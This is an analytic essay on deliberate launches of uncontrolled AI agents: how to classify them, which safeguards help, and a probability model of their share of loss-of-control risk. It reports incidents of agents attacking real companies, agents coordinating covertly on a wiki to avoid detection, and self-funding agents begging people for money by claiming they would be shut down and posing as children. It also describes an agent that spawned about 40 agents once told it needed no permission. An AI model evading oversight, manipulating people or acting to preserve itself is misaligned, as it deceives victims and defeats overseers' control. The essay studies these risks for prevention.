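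These runs are reasonable examples of accidental misalignment, since nobody wanted the models to attack real companies and the models' reasoning made the original error worse. But they don't illustrate lasting loss of control well, because each involved one agent that worked for 10 to 34 hours on its assigned exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but METR has agreed to investigate independently, with wide access to records and staff.

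Reports about other agents raise more concern about oversight. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* describes a claim by researchers, first reported by Reuters, that OpenAI agents had used a German programming wiki as a noticeboard since May. The agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits and discussed how to avoid detection. OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not been allowed to examine. If the claim is right, these agents were hiding from someone, apparently unlike Anthropic's.

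Late detection is the best reason to take the incidents seriously as failures of control. Anthropic did not find the January case until August, and its fuller search covered about 481 million transcripts. An agent with the goal of leaving could have used those seven months to do so.

There has still been no confirmed accident of the kind in the model, but this is weak evidence of how common they will be. At a rate of 0.2 accidents a month, the chance of eleven months without one would be 11%, and at 0.05 a month it would be 58%. It is also possible that no AI can yet survive without human help, in which case the period the model covers has not begun.

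### Agents that are supposed to support themselves

Deliberate launches have not produced a clear case either. ChaosGPT, an attempt to set a destructive agent loose, came almost three years before Anthropic's January incident but achieved almost nothing. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack was deliberate, but attackers usually want to keep control of their tools, so it looks more like ordinary misuse than a launch.

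The largest experiment with self-funding agents is iLands, a platform that gives them a memory, tools and budgets for their own running costs. According to Dagens PS, the company claimed to have more than 89,000 agents in early October 2026. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some of them emailed people to ask for $20, saying they would otherwise be shut down and sometimes pretending to be children.

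An agent called Pip had more success. According to SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*, Pip was about twelve days old when it wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for small paid jobs. Shevlin paid it $50 for a two-page text about its life so far. Other agents did worse, including one called Wren, which offered a local newspaper on Long Island a 700-word article for $75. According to its log of 29 September, Wren had earned nothing and had enough resources for five more days.

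By September, 173 agents had run out of money, only about 0.2% of the number claimed in October. The rest were not necessarily earning enough to cover their costs. Pip still had enough money to run for two and a half months when it wrote to Shevlin, and people can top up an agent's budget. Shevlin was also an unusually willing customer because he studies machine minds.

The platform can pause any of these agents and does so when the money runs out. It keeps their memories, and they can resume if someone pays. Like Conway Research's agents, they depend on a company that can stop them.

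A case from November 2026 is closer to a deliberate launch. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports that a developer calling himself Vechen told several leading models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. One of them, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, checked the bank balance and when its subscription would end. It then opened a cryptocurrency wallet, started about 40 other agents and entered online competitions, winning around $5 in 30 hours.

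The evidence for Vechen's conclusion that the AI no longer needed humans is thin. He reported the result himself, and nobody has verified it. The agent ran on a program he had written to let it schedule and alter its own work, and it needed Google to answer its requests. Five dollars would not have paid for many of those requests at normal prices. OhmyNews understood him to mean that the agent stopped after he cut its internet and cloud connections, although his English wording could also mean that these measures failed.

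As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a deliberately launched agent that supported itself outside the control of both its launcher and its host. One could exist undetected, but the known attempts suggest that earning money is still a serious obstacle.

### A warning or a rehearsal

If deliberate release comes first, the first agents released may be weak, because launchers don't have to wait until success is likely. A failed launch might alarm people into preparing, or its main effect might be to help the next launcher see what to change.

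The laboratory incidents show that a warning can lead developers to take more precautions. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then added new tests and stricter requirements for outside partners. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, and 30% is still high. The company has also resumed tests in which its models attack live targets, according to The Next Web.

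A deliberate launch would probably be less informative than the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Anthropic had complete transcripts, could rerun the models from any point, and published the record of the worst case. An anonymous launcher might share nothing, and nobody outside has seen the full logs of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Victims may not help much either, since two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins.

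Other launchers could reuse the agent program and wait for a better model. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If that continued, a program that failed this month could run a year later on a model that can complete tasks about eight times as long, with no extra work by its author. Computer worms improved in a similar way. Somebody corrected Code Red within a week, for example, but a programmer had to find the mistake first.

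AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses using the best closed systems. A small early attack could lead them to use that time better. But repairs can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

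An early release is therefore most useful as a warning if it does visible but limited damage while defenders still have much better models than the launcher. A release that fails unnoticed gives defenders nothing to act on, and one that fails comically could be worse, because people may remember it as a joke and assume the next attempt will be just as harmless.

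## Misuse, misalignment or a third category

Suppose someone orders an AI agent to escape human control, and it does. The agent has followed its instructions, but nobody can stop it, including the person who gave them. It is aligned with its launcher but misaligned with almost everyone else. The launch looks like misuse, but the agent resists correction much as a misaligned system would. The label matters because researchers and governments have different remedies for misuse and misalignment, and each group may assume that the other is handling deliberate launch.

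### Aligned with whom, and for how long

Whether an AI system is aligned depends on whose goals it is supposed to share. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call these people the alignment target, which could be a system's designers, its users or all of humanity. If one person launches an agent to kill everybody else, the target is that person alone, and the agent gives no weight to anyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise defines misalignment as a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The agent in this example is clearly misaligned with society, but it may be perfectly aligned with its user.

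Alignment can also be temporary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system statically aligned if its goals match the target's goals now, and dynamically aligned if they would still match after the target changed their mind. If a launcher orders an agent to wreck a country's power grid and regrets it a week later, a dynamically aligned agent would stop. An agent that nobody can stop would keep doing what the launcher wanted at launch, so it is only statically aligned.

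Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, write that an AI perfectly aligned with its developers will remain controllable. This is true if the developers want to stay in control. If they want an agent that nobody can correct, closer alignment with their wishes leaves everyone with less control. Uuk and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who pointed out that no system can fully obey the order "Disobey me". A deliberate launch avoids this paradox because the agent obeys the launcher's original order and ignores only later ones.

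### Where existing schemes put it

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), one of the earliest schemes, sorts dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was someone's purpose, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. Two of the eight resulting categories cover purposeful acts. A system designed to kill is dangerous on purpose before deployment. The category for purpose after deployment includes off-the-shelf systems that people give a harmful goal, and unsafe AIs that "machine rights fighters" help escape from a laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should be free.

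Yampolskiy's table therefore covers hostile launches and launches meant to free an AI, but reckless ones fit less well. He counts a system that doesn't cooperate with its maintainers as a design mistake, but a reckless launcher leaves out the off switch on purpose, without wanting the agent to become dangerous. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, use a simpler version with only purpose and mistake as causes. They admit that some cases are hard to place, partly because people with different ethical views may classify them differently.

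Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic risks by whether their source is intentional, structural, accidental or internal to the AI. They put the release of uncontrolled agents under malicious use, the intentional source. Their separate "rogue AIs" category covers systems that escape control because of flawed objectives, changing goals or a drive for power. But they also write that malicious actors could "intentionally create rogue AIs". A launched agent would belong under malicious use because of its origin, though it might behave like the systems in the "rogue AIs" category.

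*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest scheme. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classifies their causes by entity (human or AI), intent and timing. Each risk gets only one label for entity, which is hard to choose for a deliberate launch because a human decides to start the agent but the AI may choose everything it does afterwards. The best available label is probably "other", which covers both risks that arise from interaction between humans and AI and risks whose source was unclear. The 21% of classified risks in this group therefore do not all involve such interaction.

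Intent is just as hard to classify. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A massacre clearly meets this definition if the launcher ordered the agent to kill. A launcher who thinks there is a one in ten chance of serious harm doesn't expect it in the ordinary sense, but the harm wouldn't be unexpected either. The definition also doesn't specify whether the launcher's goal or the agent's counts when the agent harms people for reasons the launcher never considered.

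The repository's other classification, by type of harm, works better because it allows overlap. The same agent can appear both under the use of AI for mass harm and under AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outsiders would classify new risks consistently. Deliberate launch would be a good case for such a test.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) divides risks into misuse, accident and structure. Misuse is when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious, and an accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended. A risk is structural if changing any one person's behaviour would leave it much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

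A deliberate launch is misuse if only one person could carry it out, but it becomes more of a structural risk as the number of possible launchers grows. In the earlier example of ten million possible launchers, dissuading one of them would barely change the 63% yearly chance of a launch. The people who made dangerous models so widely available would have had much more influence over the risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a malfunction, although it mentions that someone might design or instruct an AI to undermine control. It says the AI would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. These conditions can hold whether or not a human wanted the outcome. Someone who deliberately launches such an AI can supply the propensity by giving it an order and much of the opportunity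 by providing tools and money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also places loss of control on a range from accidental to intentional, and includes decisions to release highly agentic systems.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also names loss of control, according to Uuk and colleagues, as one of four systemic risks that must be assessed and mitigated. Their review of 19 studies covers only loss of control that no human intended. That is a reasonable limit for a review, but a risk assessment with the same limit could miss deliberate launch.

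### Four test cases

Most of the cases can be told apart by whether the person intended the harm and whether they can still stop the agent.

| Case | Did the person intend harm? | Can they still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fraud tool under its user's control | Yes | Yes |
| An agent ordered to kill | Yes | No |
| An agent released to be free | No | No |
| A money-making agent without a stop | No, but they accepted the risk | No |

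Using an AI tool for fraud is ordinary misuse rather than a deliberate launch, because the user can switch the tool off, and the police may be able to end the fraud by arresting the user. Someone who launches an autonomous agent with orders to kill also means to do harm, but arresting that person would not stop the agent.

The freed agent is harder to classify as misuse. Its launcher may have hoped that everyone would benefit, so calling this use of AI unethical requires a moral judgement that the launcher would reject. Yampolskiy describes a similar disagreement about an AI that the Islamic State correctly designs to enforce its version of Sharia law, or one that Western designers build to enforce liberal democracy. Each AI could look malevolent to the other side. He lists this example under mistakes, which seems wrong, because the designers got what they wanted.

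It is also hard to call the freed agent misaligned. If the launcher wanted it to choose its own goals, almost any goal it chose would fit that wish. It would count as aligned with its launcher however much damage it did, so we can't judge how dangerous it is from that kind of alignment.

The money-making agent lies between accident and misuse. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy* took the post to mean that perhaps most existential risk comes from negligence that leads to an unintended disaster. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

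Zwetsloot and Dafoe give an example closer to the money-making agent. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Like the reckless launcher, they removed a safeguard for commercial reasons without wanting anyone to die.

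An agent that cannot be stopped but does little harm is also hard to classify. Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme by Stix and others that grades loss of control by severity and by how hard it is to end. The scheme has names for events that are mild and easy to end, severe and easy to end, or severe and hard to end, but none for a mild problem that nobody can end. A money-making agent could easily begin that way and become severe later.

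### An agent that drifts

An agent's goals could also change after its release. Hendrycks and colleagues call this goal drift and compare it to how people gain and lose goals during their lives. MJ Rathbun was able to rewrite the file that described its personality, and a launched agent might revise its purpose in the same way.

If an agent's goals change after launch, it could become less dangerous or more so. An agent ordered to kill might spend so long collecting computers that this becomes its main activity. An agent released to be free might begin to treat people as obstacles because they keep trying to remove it. In both cases, the agent is no longer aligned even with its launcher. "Misuse" still describes how it was released, but explains less of its behavior as its goals move further from the launcher's.

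The launcher's intention is therefore a weak basis for predicting the harm. This doesn't excuse the launcher, because anyone who knowingly removes every means of correcting an agent also makes its drift impossible to correct.

### The case for calling it misuse

A deliberate launch happens only because a person chooses to start an agent knowing that it might end up beyond control. Yampolskiy thinks this makes purposeful design the most important problem in AI safety. The danger is the purpose of the design, as with Bengio's hostile launcher, so sceptics can't count on engineers to remove it before the system is built, as they might with a side effect. A malicious designer can also deliberately include every fault that another developer might introduce by mistake.

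Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that misuse usually requires a fairly well-aligned AI. Someone who wants to become a dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores instructions. They argue that many current alignment methods therefore reduce the risk that a very capable AI takes over by itself, but increase the risk that somebody uses one to do terrible things. They cite the paper that introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a language model supplies the feedback used to train another. The paper acknowledges that the method could make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

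The trade-off is not inevitable. If an AI were aligned with every being whose interests matter morally, nobody would be left out of its goals for it to exploit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that this would be enough in practice, because other people could use the same training methods to give the system narrower goals.

Their argument fits a hostile launch less well than a dictatorship. Unlike Russell's Dr. Evil, a launcher who wants indiscriminate destruction doesn't need the agent to keep obeying. Even a crude form of static alignment might be enough. Holding back research on obedience would therefore hinder a dictator more than such a launcher.

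"Misuse" also suggests that somebody is using the agent. That is true at launch, but not if the agent is still running a year later and the person who launched it is in prison.

### The case for calling it misalignment

People who encounter a launched agent may not know who released it or why. They still have to find its copies, work out what it is trying to do and stop it from returning, as they would if it had escaped from a laboratory by accident. Uuk and colleagues similarly point out that measurements of persuasion and autonomous replication help to assess both misuse and loss of control.

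Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that society has little influence over a sufficiently powerful AI once someone has released it with the goal of disempowering humanity. That assumption is extreme, but if it holds, the AI's origin makes no practical difference after its release.

Calling these cases "misalignment" has a disadvantage, because the word usually suggests that training has gone wrong and that better training would fix it. The launcher may have deliberately given the agent the goal that everyone else objects to. Better training by the developer will not help if the launcher can undo it, and better training by the launcher could make the agent more dangerous.

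### The case for a separate category

A deliberate launch resembles misuse up to the moment the agent starts running, and misalignment afterwards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say misuse depends heavily on social conditions, such as people's motives, their access to AI and how closely others monitor them. They think these conditions matter much less in a sudden AI takeover. Social conditions can determine whether anyone deliberately launches an agent, but may have little effect on what a powerful enough agent does once it is running.

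Plans for misuse or misalignment could fail to cover people who deliberately launch autonomous AI. A plan against misuse may rely on threatening or arresting the user, and a plan against misalignment may assume that the developer wants to regain control. These people may be impossible to deter and unwilling to help regain control. Treating these cases as a separate category would remind people to prepare for both difficulties together.

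A third category would also have drawbacks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that intentional loss of control may happen with human help or through an AI acting autonomously, and a drifting agent could involve both. Adding a category for every such mixture would soon become unwieldy. A single category for deliberate launch would also group someone who wants mass death with someone who carelessly leaves a trading agent running, although preventing the two requires very different measures.

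It seems better to record the cause and the outcome separately. The agent ordered to kill and the money-making agent both lead to loss of control, the first through misuse and the second through recklessness. The freed agent can be recorded as a deliberate loss of control without deciding whether its launcher was malicious. This takes more words than a single label, but it keeps the information people need to choose a safeguard.

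### Which safeguards would help

| Case | Alignment training | Access limits | Monitoring by providers | Hardened networks | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud tool | Helps if the user can't undo it | Help | Helps, since a provider can close the account | Help only a little if the fraud targets people | Can deter the user and end the fraud |
| Agent ordered to kill | Helps little if the launcher has the weights | Help before launch | Helps if the agent rents its model or computers | Slow its spread | Deters few such launchers |
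| Agent released to be free | Helps if the launcher leaves it in place | Help before launch | Helps if the agent rents its model or computers | Slow its spread | May deter some launchers |
| Money-making agent | Often helps, unless it reduces profits | Help before launch | Often helps, since the agent deals with other businesses | Slow its spread | Can deter people who want to keep the profits |
| Agent that drifts | Could prevent drift, for good or ill | Too late once it is running | Helps if the agent rents its model or computers | Slow its spread | Too late to deter the launcher |

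Alignment training helps most when nobody wanted the agent to do harm. Someone who launches an agent to cause harm and has the model's weights has a strong reason to remove its refusals. Someone who wants to free an agent or make money with it may leave the refusals in place because they don't need harmful answers.

A very capable agent might refuse to take part in a catastrophe, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it could resist successfully if it had a firm goal of resisting misuse. Such a goal conflicts with another aim of safety research, corrigibility, which is people's ability to correct an AI's goals. A corrigible system is easier to repair after a mistake, but the person launching it can also redirect it towards mass murder.

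Methods that keep an agent's goals stable in unfamiliar situations have a similar problem, because whether stability is desirable depends on the goal the launcher chose. These methods could stop a harmless trading agent from turning to crime, but they could also stop an agent ordered to kill from abandoning that goal.

**Access limits** don't require knowing a launcher's motives. Hendrycks and colleagues propose offering dangerous capabilities only through controlled cloud services, checking who the customers are and restricting access to computing hardware. They would also require developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophic harm before publishing its weights. These measures could prevent any of the launches in the table, but they can't recall an agent that already has its own copy of the model.

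Restrictions on access to powerful AI can also cause other harm. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that keeping it in the hands of a trusted minority could help entrench a totalitarian regime. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that published weights help independent safety researchers. They are more confident about measures such as customer checks and outside risk assessments before deployment, which they expect to reduce the risks of both misuse and AI takeover. Such measures suit deliberate launch well because they would be worthwhile whether it is classed as misuse or misalignment.

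Monitoring by providers works when the agent depends on somebody else's model or computers. The money-making agent is especially exposed to monitoring because it must deal with customers and payment services. An agent that runs open weights on hijacked machines avoids most of this monitoring. Its internet traffic might still reveal it, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend research on detecting unusual behaviour even when an attacker tries to hide it.

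Hardened networks protect against an agent whatever its launcher intended. They are particularly useful if the agent spreads by breaking into computers, and much less useful if it pays for what it uses or persuades people to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that an AI's opportunity to cause harm depends partly on its access to other systems, its permissions and how critical those systems are. A launcher can give an agent every permission on their own computer, but the operator of a power station decides what it may do on the station's systems. Operators can keep those permissions narrow without guessing whether an agent will be malicious, mistaken or badly supervised.

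Law deters people most when they have something to lose. Someone who leaves out an off switch to increase profits might put it back if a court could take those profits, but someone who expects to die along with everyone else has little reason to fear prison. Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that very little could be done about malevolent AI until governments recognised its purposeful creation as a crime. Such a crime would more clearly cover an agent ordered to kill than one released out of sympathy or greed. A law could also cover those releases by prohibiting anyone from knowingly releasing a dangerous agent without a reliable way to stop it, whatever they hoped it would do.

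## How much deliberate release adds to the risk of losing control

How much to spend on these safeguards depends partly on how much deliberate launches add to the risk from accidents. If an accident will probably cause a catastrophe anyway, stopping every deliberate launch would achieve little. Bengio's FAQ includes a formula with its poll that combines the two risks. He doesn't use it to compare them, but it can show how the total changes when one is removed.

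### Bengio's poll

The poll asks readers how likely they think four statements are, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a mid-sized company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to achieve something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
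- **D:** If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

A catastrophe requires A, at least one of B and C, and a failure of the defences. If B and C are independent, the risk is:

P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D)

Bengio published the FAQ in 2023, so the ten years end in 2033. He advises people who are unsure of the four probabilities to multiply them for each set of values they consider possible and average the results.

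Multiplying your average guesses can greatly understate the risk. Suppose you think AI is equally likely to turn out powerful and cheap (P_A is 90% and defences fail 40% of the time) or disappointing (P_A is 10% and defences never fail). Your average guesses are 50% for P_A and 20% for defences failing, which multiply to 10%. But the risk is 36% in the first case and zero in the second, for an average of 18%, so multiplying the averages misses almost half of it.

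### Where deliberate launches fit in the poll

C covers anyone who gives an AI a survival goal, whether by mistake or on purpose, so B and C don't separate deliberate launches from accidental ones. Bengio asks elsewhere in the FAQ how we could be sure that nobody would give an AI such a goal on purpose. A successionist who did so would be a deliberate launcher, and so would a company that knowingly left out the off switch to save money.

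B also includes people who are not deliberate launchers, such as a general who orders an AI to win a war at any cost and fully expects to stay in command of it. It may even include people who don't see where their order leads, because "intentionally" describes the instruction and not necessarily the catastrophe.

The largest laboratories will probably have superhuman AI before a mid-sized company can afford it, and A leaves out the risk that they have an accident in the meantime. The formula may therefore make deliberate launches look more important than they are.

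### What deliberate launches add

For illustration, suppose that B covers all the deliberate launches and C all the accidents. Without deliberate launches, P_B is zero and the risk is P_A × P_C × (1 − P_D). Subtracting this from the full formula gives what the launches add:

P_A × (1 − P_D) × P_B × (1 − P_C)

The factor 1 − P_C appears because, in this model, a launch only makes a difference if no accident happens.

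Suppose P_A and P_B are both 50% and P_D is 80%. If P_C is 60%, accidents alone create a 6% risk and deliberate launches add 2 percentage points. If safety research then cuts P_C to 5%, accidents alone create a risk of only 0.5%, but launches add 4.75 points. These values are made up, but the same pattern appears across a wide range:

| P_C | Risk from accidents alone | Added by launches | Total risk | Launches' share of the total |
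|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.5 points | 9.5% | 5% |
| 60% | 6% | 2 points | 8% | 25% |
| 30% | 3% | 3.5 points | 6.5% | 54% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 4.75 points | 5.25% | 90% |

Progress against accidents therefore lowers the total risk but raises the share of it that comes from deliberate launches. Cutting P_C from 60% to 5% makes accidents twelve times less likely, but it reduces the total risk by only about a third.

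The chance of a launch is 50% in every row, but the chance that an accident would have put the world in the same danger anyway varies. When P_C is 60%, the 8% total consists of 2 points in which only a launch happens, 3 in which only an accident happens and 3 in which both do. The share in the table is the part of the total risk that would disappear if nobody launched an AI. In this row that is 2 of the 8 points, although a launch happens in 5 of them.

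The formula also gives a rough guide to where effort should go. Lowering P_B by one point reduces the total in proportion to 1 − P_C, and lowering P_C by one point reduces it in proportion to 1 − P_B. If both take the same effort, it is better to lower whichever probability is higher. For example, if P_B is 50% and P_C is 60%, it is better to work on preventing accidents until P_C falls below 50%, and then on preventing deliberate launches.

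Moving the successionists and reckless companies out of C would increase the share of the risk attributed to deliberate launches. Suppose the 60% for C combines a 50% chance of a true accident with an independent 20% chance that someone deliberately gives an AI a dangerous survival goal. The total risk is still 8%, but accidents alone account for 5 percentage points and deliberate launches add 3.

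### Testing the simplifications

B and C are probably not independent. If a developer published a superhuman model with weak safeguards, both hostile and careless orders would become more likely. In the example with P_C at 60%, launches would add nothing to the risk if they happened only in worlds that also had an accident, and 4 points if they happened mainly in worlds without one. With P_C at 5%, launches would add between 4.5 and 5 points, depending on the overlap. Whether B and C are independent therefore matters a lot when accidents are likely, but very little when they are rare.

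Defences may also improve as accidents become rarer. Defenders would need safe AI of their own, as Bengio argues, so research on safe AI could both lower P_C and raise P_D. If it cut P_C to 5% and raised P_D from 80% to 90%, launches would add 2.4 points instead of 4.75. Their share of the total would still be 90%, because better defences reduce both kinds of risk by the same proportion in this formula. We can therefore be more confident that deliberate launches will make up a growing share of the risk than that the risk from them will grow.

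Using a single P_D for both deliberate launches and accidents is hard to justify. Someone using a downloaded model will probably be some months behind the defenders, which should make a launch easier to survive than an accident at a leading laboratory. But someone hostile can give the AI the most destructive goal available, while an AI that escaped by accident might have a less harmful one.

To separate the two, let f_B be the chance that defences fail against a launch and f_C the chance that they fail against an accident. If each gets its own independent test, the risk becomes:

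P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B f_B)(1 − P_C f_C))

With both failure rates at 20% and P_C at 60%, the total risk is 10.4% instead of 8%, because defenders must now survive both events if both happen. Accidents account for 6%, and launches add 4.4 points. If launched agents are much easier to stop, so that f_B is only 5%, launches add 1.1 points. If P_C also falls to 5%, the risk from accidents drops to 0.5% and launches add 1.2 points. Lowering P_C still raises the deliberate share of the risk, from 15% to 71%, but the risk involved is much smaller than in the original example.

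The poll also treats B as something that happens once. If ten people launched agents and defences had an independent 80% chance of stopping each one, they would stop all ten only 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of stopping all ten, they would need about a 98% chance of stopping each one. Someone answering the poll should therefore choose a P_D that covers every attempt. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since defenders and later launchers could both learn from a failure.

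### Cutting access a thousandfold

Bengio says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". Whether this is true depends on how many people would launch a dangerous AI to begin with. If λ is the expected number of such people, and they act independently, the chance of at least one launch is about 1 − e^(−λ), the rare-actor formula for a large population.

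| Expected launchers before | After | Chance of a launch before | After | Reduction in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1% | 0.001% | 995-fold |
| 1 | 0.001 | 63% | 0.1% | 632-fold |
| 10 | 0.01 | over 99.9% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 100 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 11-fold |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | Almost none |

With ten expected launchers, a thousandfold cut in access reduces the chance of a launch only about a hundredfold. The first few cuts barely lower the chance, because a launch is still almost certain with five expected launchers. With ten thousand, even a thousandfold cut barely helps, because it still leaves ten.

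His remark is more plausible if most launches fail. Suppose each of the ten expected launchers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the restriction, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls about 950-fold, from 9.5% to 0.01%. So a restriction may prevent a catastrophe even if it doesn't prevent the first launch.

Restrictions may also fail to stop people who can steal the model. If one of the ten expected launchers could do so, a thousandfold cut for the other nine would lower the chance of a launch only from almost 100% to 64%. The overall risk also includes accidents at the organisations that keep their access. If P_C stayed at 60% while the chance of a launch fell from almost 100% to 1%, the total in the earlier example would fall only from 10% to about 6%. Restrictions would have to prevent accidents as well for the total to fall by nearly a thousandfold.

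### Surveys that divide the risk by cause

None of the main expert surveys has a separate question about deliberate launch, though answers to one might be better than invented numbers. Researchers had focused mostly on AI systems that undermine human control without anyone intending it, according to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025.

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of six scenarios was to have been the cause. Of these, 75 responded. The options were three scenarios involving misaligned AI, a war made worse by AI, other intentional misuse of AI, and any other scenario. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "any other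 scenario".

These medians make misuse look about as likely as any one of the three misalignment scenarios, but the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%. Respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one of them, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* objected that the definition of catastrophe mixed using too much AI with using too little, since it included disasters that better use of AI could have prevented. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers answered it before anyone could download a capable agent.

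The most detailed recent figures come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses:

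| Risk | With no new safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Saeri and colleagues put harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. A deliberate launch could belong in any of the three rows, and the rows can't be added together because one disaster might count in all of them. The experts apparently expected practical safeguards to reduce deliberate attacks and misalignment by similar proportions. This doesn't support the idea that the deliberate share will grow soon, but the experts were asked about safeguards in general, not about what would happen if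 alignment research alone succeeded.

Experts pay less attention to deliberate harm when the question is about smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about events that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2050 at 62%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate human weaponisation of AI ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. But many cyberattacks are deliberate, so the ranking probably understates intentional harm.

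Other surveys measure worry instead of probability. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that 11% of researchers were most worried about malicious use and 10% about misuse, compared with 3% about an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey, 72% of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to American national security. Those adversaries would mostly want to keep control of their tools, so the figure is weak evidence about deliberate launches.

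Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models to choose, from four options, the main cause of a catastrophe that wiped out or permanently disempowered humanity. "Malicious use", which expressly included deliberately spreading uncontrolled agents, received a share of the answers that rounded to 0%. Rogue AI, described as the difficulty of controlling agents much smarter than people, received 88%. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data. The results are therefore better evidence of what people have written about than of what is likely to happen.

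Together, the human surveys suggest that experts take deliberate harm about as seriously as misalignment over the next few years, though safety researchers in 2020 thought misalignment more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. None of these surveys can provide a value for P_B, because their "misuse" category includes everyone who uses AI to do harm while staying in control of it and excludes well-meaning people who would set an AI free.

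### Why launches might add little

Someone could accept that people will launch dangerous agents and still think it hardly matters, for either of two reasons. One is that accidents will come first or happen anyway. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, mentions Steve Byrnes as someone who worries mainly about misaligned AI attacking, perhaps by setting off a nuclear war, before society has strengthened its defences. This view implies a high P_C in the formula. If P_C is 90%, launches add half a percentage point to a 9% risk.

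The other reason is that defences will hold. If P_D is 99%, launches add 0.1 percentage points when P_C is 60% and about 0.24 when it is 5%. Launches might make up nearly all of the remaining risk, but that risk would be very small. Bengio doubts that friendly AIs would be enough protection. He adds in the FAQ that current cyber defences deal with single programs carefully written by people, and might fail against many different ones launched at once.

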